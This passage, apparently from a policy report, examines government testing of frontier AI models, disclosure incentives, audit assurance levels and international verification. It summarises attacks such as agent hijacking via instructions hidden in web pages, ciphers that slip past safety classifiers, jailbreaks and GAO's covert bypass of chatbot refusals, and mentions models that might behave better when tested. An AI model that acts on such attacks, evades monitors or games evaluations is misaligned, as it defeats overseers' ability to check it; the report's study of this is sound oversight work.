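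The Associated Press also reported that the White House had asked the centre to report informally to one of the White House's offices, but did not say which one. The informality is worrying. If the president moved the centre by a published order, Congress could ask who approves its findings and expect an answer. Under an informal arrangement, the centre officially remains part of the Commerce Department, but its staff may need someone else's approval. If an official softened a finding, outsiders would have no earlier version to compare it with.

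### What developers have repaired

The best-documented effect of government testing is that developers fix flaws in their systems. In autumn 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI described flaws the two institutes had found and what the companies had done about them. The details below come from Whittaker's summary in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*.

The fastest repair was to ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer for its user. The US centre found two new vulnerabilities in it, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken remote control of the agent's session and impersonated the user. The testers exploited the vulnerabilities by combining ordinary software flaws with "agent hijacking", tricking an AI agent into following an attacker's instructions, for example by hiding them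 in a web page. The attack worked about half the time.

UK AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it "helpful-only" versions of the models, which don't refuse requests, and let it read the reasoning of the monitor that detects dangerous conversations. With that access, the testers could see why an attack had succeeded. They found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI changed the product, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its classifiers.

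Both institutes attacked several versions of Anthropic's "Constitutional Classifiers", which screen Claude's inputs and outputs. One successful attack hid a harmful request in a cipher that the model could decode but the classifier did not detect. Anthropic changed the system's architecture as well as adjusting particular filters, which is a better response than blocking one cipher because an attacker can always invent another.

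These accounts are credible on the main point, because companies don't normally invent embarrassing flaws in their own products. They are much weaker evidence of how often developers act on the findings, because Anthropic and OpenAI chose which cases to describe and would probably have left out any flaw they had decided not to fix. An OSART follow-up, by contrast, covers every finding. UK AISI and the US centre did something similar when they attacked successive versions of the same defences, but nobody published a full list of findings showing which flaws remained unfixed.

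A company would want to fix these flaws anyway. OpenAI gains nothing if strangers can take over its customers' sessions. A test showing that a model is extremely good at hacking is harder to act on, because customers are paying partly for that ability. The developer can't simply patch the skill out, but it can add guardrails, restrict who gets the model, or not release it at all.

A government can still use such a result to warn the people who might be attacked. After UK AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, ministers sent an open letter to British businesses, calling on boards to make cybersecurity a priority (Computing, *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*). Anthropic only had to provide the original access, but the warning also required publication, or at least a government willing to act on a finding in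 public.

### Effects on release

It is hard to tell whether a government test has ever delayed a release, because the developer and the government can both keep the test, the result and the original release date secret. Several events in 2026 resemble such a delay, but no public account of them describes testers finding a problem before release and the developer postponing the launch as a result.

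The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June is the nearest case to government testing blocking a release. The government had found weaknesses in Anthropic's guardrails, and the US centre seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline. But both models had already been released, and Transformer concluded that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision. Transformer described a contest among people with access to the president, including the Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders. The head of the US centre was briefed on the model's capabilities and later held technical meetings with Anthropic.

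GPT-5.6 reached customers more slowly because the administration asked OpenAI to limit the launch. According to Transformer, the US centre again had only a minor role in the decision. The government's influence on the release is well documented, but no published test result explains its request.

Government testers found something alarming in GPT-6 Astra before its release, and OpenAI launched the model while UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments. The launch may have been reasonable, since UK AISI had tested Astra without the public version's cyber guardrails and the attacks were simulated. But it shows that a worrying result does not automatically delay a launch, even when the developer itself publishes the result.

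Developers have held models back because of their own tests. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its set limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). WSOC-TV reported that on 30 November Anthropic announced a six-week delay to the next stage of developing its latest model, to strengthen the model's safety. UK AISI's letter came the same day, but WSOC-TV's report does not connect the delay with a government test. In April, Anthropic had also limited Mythos Preview to selected companies, which were to use it for defence.

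These expensive decisions suggest that a developer's own testers have more influence over a launch than a government's. Internal testers can test throughout development and take a problem straight to the people who set the release date. An outside institute with a few days or weeks near the end has to persuade a company that has already planned its launch. But when a company relies on internal tests, it also decides how bad a result has to be before it acts.

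### The restriction on foreign access

The June order against Anthropic applied to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. It therefore covered a Canadian engineer working in Seattle as well as a bank in Toronto. This scope is consistent with American export rules, which can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But a company that does not know its customers' nationalities can hardly obey such an order without cutting off nearly everyone, which may be why American organisations lost access too.

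Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed ten days earlier, ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* lists this among the order's four most notable features. But the order did not protect Anthropic from export controls, and for a customer who had lost access, it made no difference whether the cause was an export control or a licensing requirement.

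A developer that declines to be tested still breaks no rule, but officials can restrict a model they have never tested, based on a news report or a customer's complaint. The developer is therefore partly choosing how well informed those officials will be. That is a good reason to accept the test, particularly for a company that believes its guardrails will hold. A company that doubts its guardrails might prefer to have only the British institute examine them, since Britain can't apply American export controls. But a finding might still reach Washington, because the British and American institutes have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and testing.

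Unpredictability makes the pressure worse. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that when the US centre announced new testing agreements in May, the administration did not disclose what controls, if any, it would impose in response to the results. On 3 August five Democratic senators called the government's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked for an unclassified explanation within 30 days. They feared that customers who could lose an American model overnight would switch to Chinese ones. A developer that knew which results would lead to a two-week restriction and which to none could decide sensibly how much to show, but without a published rule, a cautious lawyer would advise it to show as little as it can without harming its relations with the government.

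### What follows a nuclear finding

Nuclear plant managers also invite reviewers, even though their government can shut the plant down and their national regulator receives the OSART report. Compulsory powers evidently don't ruin a voluntary review. But the managers know the regulator's rules and what will happen to the report. The IAEA lifts its restrictions on an OSART report unless the state objects, whereas an AI test result stays private unless somebody decides to publish it.

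WANO keeps its reviews of individual plants confidential, and the American tests since June seem to be confidential too. But chief executives still feel pressure from WANO's ratings because they can see how their plants compare with others. If OpenAI and Anthropic each learn only their own score in a classified test, neither is under pressure to match a competitor's better result. The public then doesn't see the results, and the peer pressure that might justify the secrecy is missing.

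Before the IAEA referred North Korea to the Security Council in 1993, a board of member states judged the country against a public agreement. In June 2026 the US government acted alone in judging Anthropic and gave only an outline of its reasons. Its decision led Anthropic to tighten its guardrails within weeks, whereas the IAEA's referral never led to access to North Korea's two suspected sites. But every IAEA member learned what North Korea was accused of and that the matter remained unresolved. In Anthropic's case, apart from Britain, whose institute had tested both of the company's models before their release, most governments had little basis for judging how dangerous the flaw had been or whether Anthropic had fixed it.

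## What an outsider can infer from a reported test

An outsider has to judge a tested model from what the developer or the institute reports, if either reports anything. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how far a report should change a reader's mind. To use it, the reader has to estimate how likely it seemed before the test that the model was dangerous, how likely the same report would be if the model were dangerous, and how likely it would be if the model were safe.

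All the figures in the worked example below are invented. Neither institute has published how many dangerous models its tests would miss, and probably neither could, because nobody has a large collection of models known to be dangerous to try the tests on. The example also treats each model as either dangerous or not, although real models are dangerous to different degrees.

### A clean result, believed and doubted

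Suppose there are 1,000 models and 200 of them are dangerous, so the chance of danger before any test is 20 per cent. The test catches 70 per cent of the dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of the safe ones. It therefore flags 140 dangerous models and 80 safe ones, while 60 dangerous models and 720 safe ones pass. Of the 780 models that pass, 60 are dangerous, or about 7.7 per cent. As a formula:

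*P(dangerous, given a clean result) = (0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.077*

Here 0.3 is the chance that a dangerous model passes and 0.9 is the chance that a safe one does.

Now suppose the reader thinks there is an even chance that the institute would issue a clean report whatever the test found. Half of the models, 100 dangerous and 400 safe, then get a clean report automatically. The other half get one only if they pass the test, and 30 dangerous models and 360 safe ones do. That makes 890 clean reports, 130 of them on dangerous models, so a model with a clean report has about a 14.6 per cent chance of being dangerous.

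Even if the institute was honest throughout, the reader's doubt about its honesty reduces the report's value by more than half. The report lowers the reader's estimate of the chance of danger by 5.4 percentage points instead of 12.3.

A developer can also make a clean result weaker evidence of safety without anyone lying. Suppose it takes its model to three institutes and publishes one clean result if it gets any. If the tests err independently, a dangerous model gets at least one clean result about 66 per cent of the time, and a safe model nearly always does. A reader who knows this should put the chance of danger at about 14.1 per cent after seeing the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms of engagement to stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors.

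### What silence reveals

Suppose instead that institutes test all 1,000 models and publish all the clean results but none of the bad ones. The 220 models without a published result are then the ones that the test flagged. Since 140 of them are dangerous, the lack of a published result raises the chance that a model is dangerous to about 64 per cent, the same as a published bad result would.

But suppose half of all models go untested or unreported for unrelated reasons, perhaps because the testers were busy or the work was classified. That leaves 500 models without a published result, 100 of them dangerous. Among the other 500, the test flags 70 dangerous models and 40 safe ones, and nobody publishes those results. The reader now sees no result for 610 models, of which 170 are dangerous. Silence therefore raises the chance of danger only to about 28 per cent, because most of the results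 are missing for unrelated reasons.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist selling closed boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the number but can stay silent. A buyer should assume that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by advertising them. By the same logic, a buyer should infer from a label promising at least six apples that the box holds exactly six. The seller can foresee these inferences, and so does best by stating the true number.

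Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misreport them. If communication is free and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", assuming that any withheld fact is very unfavourable. The salesman's best reply is to reveal everything.

AI testing doesn't meet Milgrom's condition that the buyer can tell when the seller is withholding information. American reviews can stay secret, so an outsider can't tell whether a result was hidden or the test never happened.

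Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information that would change the share price but not the company's future earnings. One answer, explained in *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026), is that a manager with bad news can pretend to have no news, because a manager who has none can't prove it. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds that full disclosure also fails in several later models when people can't prove that they lack evidence.

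The apples show how much cover this provides. Suppose that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and that a share *q* of sellers have not counted their apples. Sellers who have counted will keep quiet if they have fewer than some cut-off number *t*. A version of Dye's model that Bertomeu and colleagues reproduce gives, for this case:

*q* × (50 − *t*) = (1 − *q*) × *t*² ÷ 200

If half of the sellers have not counted, *t* is about 41, so buyers value an unlabelled box at about 41 apples and a seller with two apples gains a lot by saying nothing. Even if only one seller in ten has not counted, a seller with fewer than about 24 apples can still stay silent and pass as someone who has not counted.

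Disclosure can also have drawbacks of its own. In the model Bertomeu and colleagues propose, a manager discloses only if the firm's value, minus the cost of disclosing it, is at least the price investors would pay for a silent firm. Investors don't know the cost, so they can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or a high disclosure cost. A silent AI developer could likewise have bad news, or it could have another reason not to publish. Publishing a jailbreak might help criminals, or an official might have asked the company to keep a finding quiet.

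People sometimes volunteer bad news. In a sample of companies' earnings forecasts, Bertomeu and colleagues found many negative surprises, even though the classic models would rule them out. Reputation may be one reason. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) describes a model by Schantl and Wagenhofer in which managers hide moderately bad news but disclose very bad news, because hiding it would hurt their reputation more than it would benefit them. OpenAI's decision to publish GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks on outside targets fits that pattern, though OpenAI may have had other reasons. If developers behave this way, they are most likely to hide moderately bad findings.

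All of this assumes that readers think carefully about silence, and many don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which one player could disclose information to another or withhold it. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The senders predicted this fairly accurately and withheld unfavourable information. AI customers rarely get such feedback, because they seldom learn the results of unpublished tests.

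### Why some claims are easier to believe

The reader who thinks there is an even chance that the institute issues clean reports automatically should give a bad result as much weight as a reader who fully trusts the institute. An institute determined to issue a clean report would not have published a bad result, so the result must have come from a real test. Admissions against the speaker's interest are so persuasive for the same reason. The suspicious reader would expect a bad report for 35 per cent of dangerous models and 5 per cent of safe ones. The ratio is still seven to one, as it would be for a fully trusted institute, so the chance of danger still rises to about 64 per cent.

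Whether a reported result counts as an admission depends on the audience. If UK AISI reports that an American model is very good at hacking, a cautious customer may see an embarrassing disclosure, an investor an advertisement, and a rival government a threat. If a reader thinks there is an even chance that the institute would announce a dangerous capability whatever it found, the announcement should raise their estimate of the chance of danger only to about 28 per cent.

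A demonstrated capability is harder to exaggerate. When a model takes over a simulated network, the testers have a record of each step, which other specialists can check for mistakes or cheating. If this cut false alarms from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, a flagged model would have about a 95 per cent chance of being dangerous.

If other people can reproduce a result, readers don't have to trust whoever first reported it. Grossman's diamond seller can promise a refund if an objective party finds that the stone weighs less than stated, and a buyer needs only a scale to check. In the worked example, two clean results from tests with independent errors would lower the estimated chance of danger to about 2.7 per cent. But two institutes that use the same tasks and methods would miss many of the same dangers, so the second clean result might add very little. Repeating a test on an unreleased model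 also requires the developer's help.

The developer benefits if people believe a report of "no serious risk found", and the testers have no successful attack to show anyone. The report's value depends on how thoroughly they tested, which the phrase leaves out. The word "serious" is also too vague to check. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Patients can't verify the claim because he hasn't specified what "best" means.

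More precise wording helps an outsider judge how much weight to give a result. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for a short audit: after three weeks of testing through the developer's interface, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". The reader learns how long the auditors had, what access they used and what danger they looked for.

Even this sentence can mislead someone who reads it as a judgement on the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", meaning a conclusion about the whole drawn from an isolated part. A developer might submit its best-behaved public model while its staff use a riskier one internally. It might also change a filter or connect the model to a new tool the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold, and to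 lapse automatically when those conditions change.

### A customer, an ally and a rival

Readers who see the same clean report can reasonably end up with different beliefs. The table keeps the invented test and the 20 per cent starting point, and changes only the reader's estimate of the chance that the clean report was automatic.

| Chance that the clean report was automatic | Chance of danger after reading it |
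|---|---|
| 0% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 14.6% |
| 90% | 19.0% |
| 100% | 20.0% |

A British hospital buying an AI service might put the chance of an automatic clean report at 10 per cent, because UK AISI is part of the hospital's own government and has published findings that embarrassed developers. At that probability, the hospital gets most of the benefit of the test. It should worry more about relevance, since the model it buys may differ from the one UK AISI examined. It may also overlook models for which no result exists, as many players did in the experiments by Jin and colleagues.

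An allied government may trust the institute just as much, but it can also ask officials how the test worked, and it gains a lot from knowing the method as well as the result. Suppose it learns that the testers had three days and could not see the model's raw reasoning. It might then estimate that the test catches only 30 per cent of dangerous models, rather than 70 per cent. A clean result would leave the chance of danger at about 16 per cent, even if the ally is certain everyone was honest.

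A rival government that suspects the developer and the tester of acting together might think there is a 90 per cent chance that the report would be clean whatever the test found. A clean report would then change that government's estimate by only one percentage point. Officials in Beijing could point out that the White House asked American developers to withhold models even from Britain until the US government had tested them. Officials in Washington would be just as doubtful about a clean report from a Chinese institute on a Chinese model.

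A customer wants to know about one product, whereas a rival wants to know whether the other side has any model that it could use in an attack. Even an honest and thorough report on GPT-6 Astra can't show this, because OpenAI might have a dangerous model that it never submitted.

### Can an invited review assure a rival?

The case that it can't runs as follows:

1. The developer and its home government control whether a test happens and which model the testers receive, and they can influence what becomes public.
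2. The rival can't observe how they make these decisions.
3. They would benefit if the rival believed a false clean report.
4. As far as the rival can tell, a clean report is therefore almost as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one.
5. A report that is equally likely in both cases gives the rival no reason to change its estimate.

The last premise is just Bayes' rule. The description of who controls the test fits the present arrangements fairly well. So does the claim that rivals can't see the decisions, since both governments keep most of the terms private. The claim about benefits is usually right, but a government that wants both sides to slow down has a reason to be truthful about its own dangerous models, because its warnings would otherwise lack evidence.

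Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. A testing institute may tell the truth for several reasons, even if it has a motive and an opportunity to deceive.

Reputation gives an institute one reason to report its tests honestly. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) note that economists have long regarded reputations and brand names as private devices for getting people to keep their contracts when no outside authority enforces them. Similarly, other countries would have little reason to trust UK AISI's advice if they learned that it had endorsed a model it knew to be dangerous. But reputation deters only lies that are likely to come out, and an institute that tests in private could conceal one for years. A government might also sacrifice its institute's reputation for a large enough military advantage.

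An honest institute can also be fooled by a developer. In an interview for the website Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel cars detected official emissions tests and polluted less during them. The emissions testers' reputation did not prevent this. A rival that trusts the institute's honesty must therefore also trust the developer's, or believe that the institute could have detected a deception.

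A rival can learn more from a series of reports than from one. In the worked example, an honest institute gives clean results to 78 per cent of models, so it would issue five in a row about 29 per cent of the time, while an institute that approves everything would always do so. A rival that initially thought the two equally likely should, after five clean reports, put the chance that the institute is honest at 22 per cent. That chance falls with each clean report, until a bad one shows that the institute doesn't approve everything automatically.

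A dishonest institute could publish a few harmless criticisms to make a later lie more credible, so a criticism is better evidence of honesty when the institute risks something by publishing it. Reporting a minor flaw that the developer has already fixed carries almost no risk. UK AISI took a larger risk when it published a higher rate of simulated attacks by Astra than OpenAI had, because it depends on OpenAI for access to the next model. The report is decent evidence that UK AISI does more than repeat developers' claims, but weaker evidence of what it would do if the British or American government badly wanted a test to find no problems.

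The US centre can't build a public record of this kind while it publishes no assessments of individual models, and even an honest record of private tests would not persuade Beijing.

The replies show that "cannot assure" is too strong as a general claim. An invited review can convince a rival that a particular danger exists, and a long record of damaging admissions can make clean reports somewhat more believable. But the argument is sound where the stakes are highest. A rival deciding whether to limit its own military AI would be reckless to rely on a clean report about a model the other side chose, tested by an institute the other side could exclude.

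The argument also doesn't apply to every arrangement that begins with consent, as the NPT shows, because assurance is undermined by the host's continuing control after it agrees to the review.

### What would raise a rival's confidence

Brundage and colleagues describe in some detail what each degree of confidence requires. They propose that private auditors examine developers as whole companies, and they define four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs). Miles Brundage, the lead author, is a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such audits (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). He therefore has an interest in the idea's success, but he and his colleagues are candid about what each level would miss.

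| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; tests through the developer's interface, plus some internal documents | Deliberate concealment; abilities that are hard to bring out |
| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to internals, interviews with staff, repeats of the company's own tests | Hidden systems; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models, records and staff, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring or the chips; collusion among several parties |
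| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams | Completely new methods of evasion |

UK AISI tested Astra with the raw reasoning visible and the cyber guardrails off. This resembles AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the peak of current practice. At that level, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. A customer can reasonably accept this, but a rival worries that the company may be deceiving the auditors.

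Brundage and colleagues accept that, when the stakes are very high, even AAL-3 would not be enough for someone who expects the company to exploit every chance to deceive. They call AAL-4 "treaty-grade" and suggest that it may eventually be needed to verify cooperation between the United States and China. In January 2026 they considered it infeasible but thought it might be ready by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They guess that it would cost several million dollars a year per company, a small part of UK AISI's budget, so the technology is a bigger obstacle than the money.

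Some features of the higher levels, including independence among auditors, directly address the problems in the worked example. Suppose a rival thinks each of three audit teams has a one-in-two chance of colluding with the developer. If the teams decide independently, the chance that all three collude is one in eight. If the same government appoints and pays all three, the chance may still be one in two. For AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues want independently selected teams with no shared dependencies, and suggest that representatives of several countries may have to take part.

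They also want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. This addresses the problem Dye identified, because a recorded refusal is hard to pass off as a lack of information. An institute could do something similar today by publishing which models it had asked to test and whether each test took place. If this reduced the share of unexplained silences in the worked example from 50 per cent to 10, silence would raise an outsider's estimate of the chance of danger to 49 per cent instead of 28. Developers would then have much less to gain from hiding a bad result.

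At the highest levels, auditors could verify only narrow claims. The sample conclusion for AAL-3 is that nobody has carried out an undisclosed training run above an agreed size, and the one for AAL-4 concerns agreed restrictions on fine-tuning. Neither means that a model is safe. A rival might still prefer such claims, because inspectors can check computing use against records and hardware, whereas whether a model is safe is a matter of judgement.

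Rivals might also contribute to the tests. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and UK AISI have tried software from a group called OpenMined that runs evaluations inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a chip. The software is meant to let testers keep their questions secret while the developer protects its model. In principle, a rival could supply some of the questions, so it would no longer depend on the other side's choice of test. The rival would still need proof that the right model was inside the enclave. The trials so far have used only small systems that were not in commercial use.

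Brundage and colleagues cautiously assume that competing governments won't give each other deep access, so they suggest independent auditors as go-betweens. They add that direct access is conceivable, since states have inspected each other's missile sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about inspection. They acknowledge that many of the ideal technical tools don't exist yet, but argue that access such as physical visits to data centres can often replace them. Verification would then depend less on new technology and more on whether governments will admit foreign inspectors to some of their most valuable buildings.

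No single verification method is likely to be enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, groups the options into six layers and warns that badly combined mechanisms can create new weaknesses rather than offset existing ones. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the United States set up a dedicated project at one of its Department of Energy laboratories to develop verification methods, including on-site inspections and remote sensing.

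*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement under which states would build verification features into many of their AI chips and use them to prove that they were following shared rules. The chips would not enforce the rules. Each state would know that if it broke them or stopped supplying proof, the others would retaliate, probably by ceasing to comply themselves. A state that was following the rules would therefore have a strong reason to keep supplying proof, and its rivals would have reason to suspect a violation if it stopped.

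## What foreign governments can learn from shared tests and from tests without permission

A government that wants to know what another country's AI model can do may be able to ask an institute that has already tested it. Otherwise it has to wait until the model is public and test it without permission. Britain can do both with American models, while China usually has to wait for their release.

### What allies share

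The closest partnership dates from 1 April 2024, when Britain and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two countries' institutes intended to develop shared testing methods, explore staff exchanges and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* also lists sharing "model access", which the government's summary does not mention. Access would be the most valuable thing to share, because a partner that has it can repeat a test and catch mistakes instead of taking the findings on trust.

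According to the government's summary, the memorandum allows the institutes to exchange information only as far as national laws and "contracts" permit. If OpenAI's agreement with the US centre kept a finding confidential, the memorandum would not entitle UK AISI to see it. In late 2024, developers let the two institutes jointly test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. But a developer's consent may no longer be enough for such tests, since the White House asked in 2026 to test new models first.

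Britain's agreement with Australia is more modest. Ministers arranged to sign it in Canberra on 25 May 2026. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* promises that the two countries will share research findings and information on what models can do, and work together on best practice. It also mentions possible staff exchanges, but not sharing models. Australian testers could rerun a British test on a released model if UK AISI gave them the tasks, but they would also need the developer's permission to run it on an unreleased one.

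Test findings can be useful to a foreign government even if it has no access to the model. If UK AISI told the Australian government that a forthcoming model was much better at hacking, Australia could warn its power companies. UK AISI's unpublished terms with the developer determine whether it may give such a warning before release.

### Joint exercises

A wider group of governments runs joint exercises through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In the second exercise, members tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). This matters particularly to small countries, because an American developer may have tested its guardrails much more thoroughly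 in English than in Korean or Swahili.

The third exercise, which the network published in July 2025, tested AI agents. Britain, Singapore and Japan led it, and the tasks covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The members divided up the work, and the EU's AI Office was one of three that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The purpose was to align the members' methods. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* does not list the US centre among the participants.

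The members found that agents can mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them, because they may not recognize which documents are private or who will read their messages. They also found that automated and human evaluators could reach different verdicts on the same task (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026). The second finding matters more for sharing, because if Japan receives a British score for how often an agent leaks data, it also needs to know who decided what counted as a leak. Singapore and South Korea studied the problem further in their own joint evaluation, published in June 2026.

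Members can repeat exercises on released models without a developer's help. Membership is not publicly known to bring access to unreleased ones.

### American tests of Chinese models

The US centre can test most leading Chinese models without permission because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the centre to evaluate China's frontier models and publish the results.

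In its first such evaluation, in September 2025, the centre compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests and the American models with 8 per cent, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

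In spring 2026, the centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud hardware. The testers first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that they had set the model up properly. They then ran nine benchmarks that the centre had chosen before seeing any results. Two of these were not public, so DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained the model on their answers.

To combine the results, the centre treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

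*p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))*

The centre then converts ability to a points scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5 therefore has about a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied about two. Both sets of results could be accurate, because V4 Pro roughly matched the leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report and did worse on some it left out. V4 Pro's performance relative to American models also varied a lot between tests, which the eight-month figure does not show. It scored higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks but solved only 44 per cent of a private software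 test, compared with Opus's 60 per cent.

Other governments can check such a result because they can download the same weights. UK AISI did something close to this when it compared V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, with closed models on hacking tasks. It estimated that the two models were four to seven months behind, according to *Updates on AISI's work*. The American and British estimates are compatible, since the American one covered five subjects and the British one covered only hacking.

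### Criticisms of the American tests

Foreign governments can reasonably suspect the centre of bias. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the first DeepSeek report as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". The centre also measures how often models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, but in its summaries it reports no similar measure for American official narratives. The measurements can still be informative. CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English, so a customer who tested it only in English would miss most of the problem.

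Some of the centre's later findings were less convenient for Washington. V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and publicly known attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2. A centre that only wanted to promote American products would have had little reason to publish either.

The guardrail tests have a subtler weakness, because the centre ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers rather than through Z.ai's online service, which might have extra filters. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) acknowledges that results from the service could differ, especially on security and guardrails. The American models were tested with their public filters on. The comparison is therefore fair for a company that downloads GLM-5.2, but less so for one that buys access from Z.ai.

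Testers can miss problems even when they have a model's weights. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". A model could behave well until a prompt contains a rare phrase that no tester tried.

The choice of test can also reverse the ranking. A Security, an Israeli company, had models search purpose-built web applications for planted weaknesses, using its own system of four cooperating agents. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of them in every run and outperformed five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, Infosecurity Magazine reported. A Security ran each model only three times, included no Anthropic model, and tested the models inside its own product. Still, the result shows that a model can trail on the US centre's benchmarks and be excellent at a particular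 hacking task.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, UK AISI and the US centre jointly tested another Moonshot model, Kimi K3. Moonshot had released it to the public on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their results on 23 July.

They tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks based on real flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model had to build as powerful an attack as it could. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 per cent (CAISI, 2026), while the leading American models averaged 76 per cent (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, whereas the American models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

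The institutes also used "The Last Ones", UK AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3's guardrails did not stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The institutes ran only some of their usual tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. Kimi K3's overall hacking score came from a single benchmark, so its margin of error was wider than the other models'. Small differences between reports also need to be read with care. GLM-5.2 scored about 21 per cent on the same 41 tasks in the US centre's report of 8 July, three points lower than in the joint report.

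The timing was unusually useful because it gave companies a few days to prepare before anyone could download the model and remove its guardrails. TechInformed reported that Moonshot later released the weights.

The US centre published its GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 results after officials had told it to stop publishing model assessments, so the halt seems to have mainly affected reports about American models.

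### Covert tests of American chatbots

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, tested four American products, Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, without telling their developers. It chose them because they were widely used. The investigators randomly assigned two products to a scenario about a bombing and the other two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid.

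All four products refused some requests, removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators got past these protections and obtained usable information from each product in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk (2026). Outside experts helped check the resulting plans, which GAO judged largely viable. GAO published the findings on 18 November but withheld the prompts, the methods and the name of the product behind each result.

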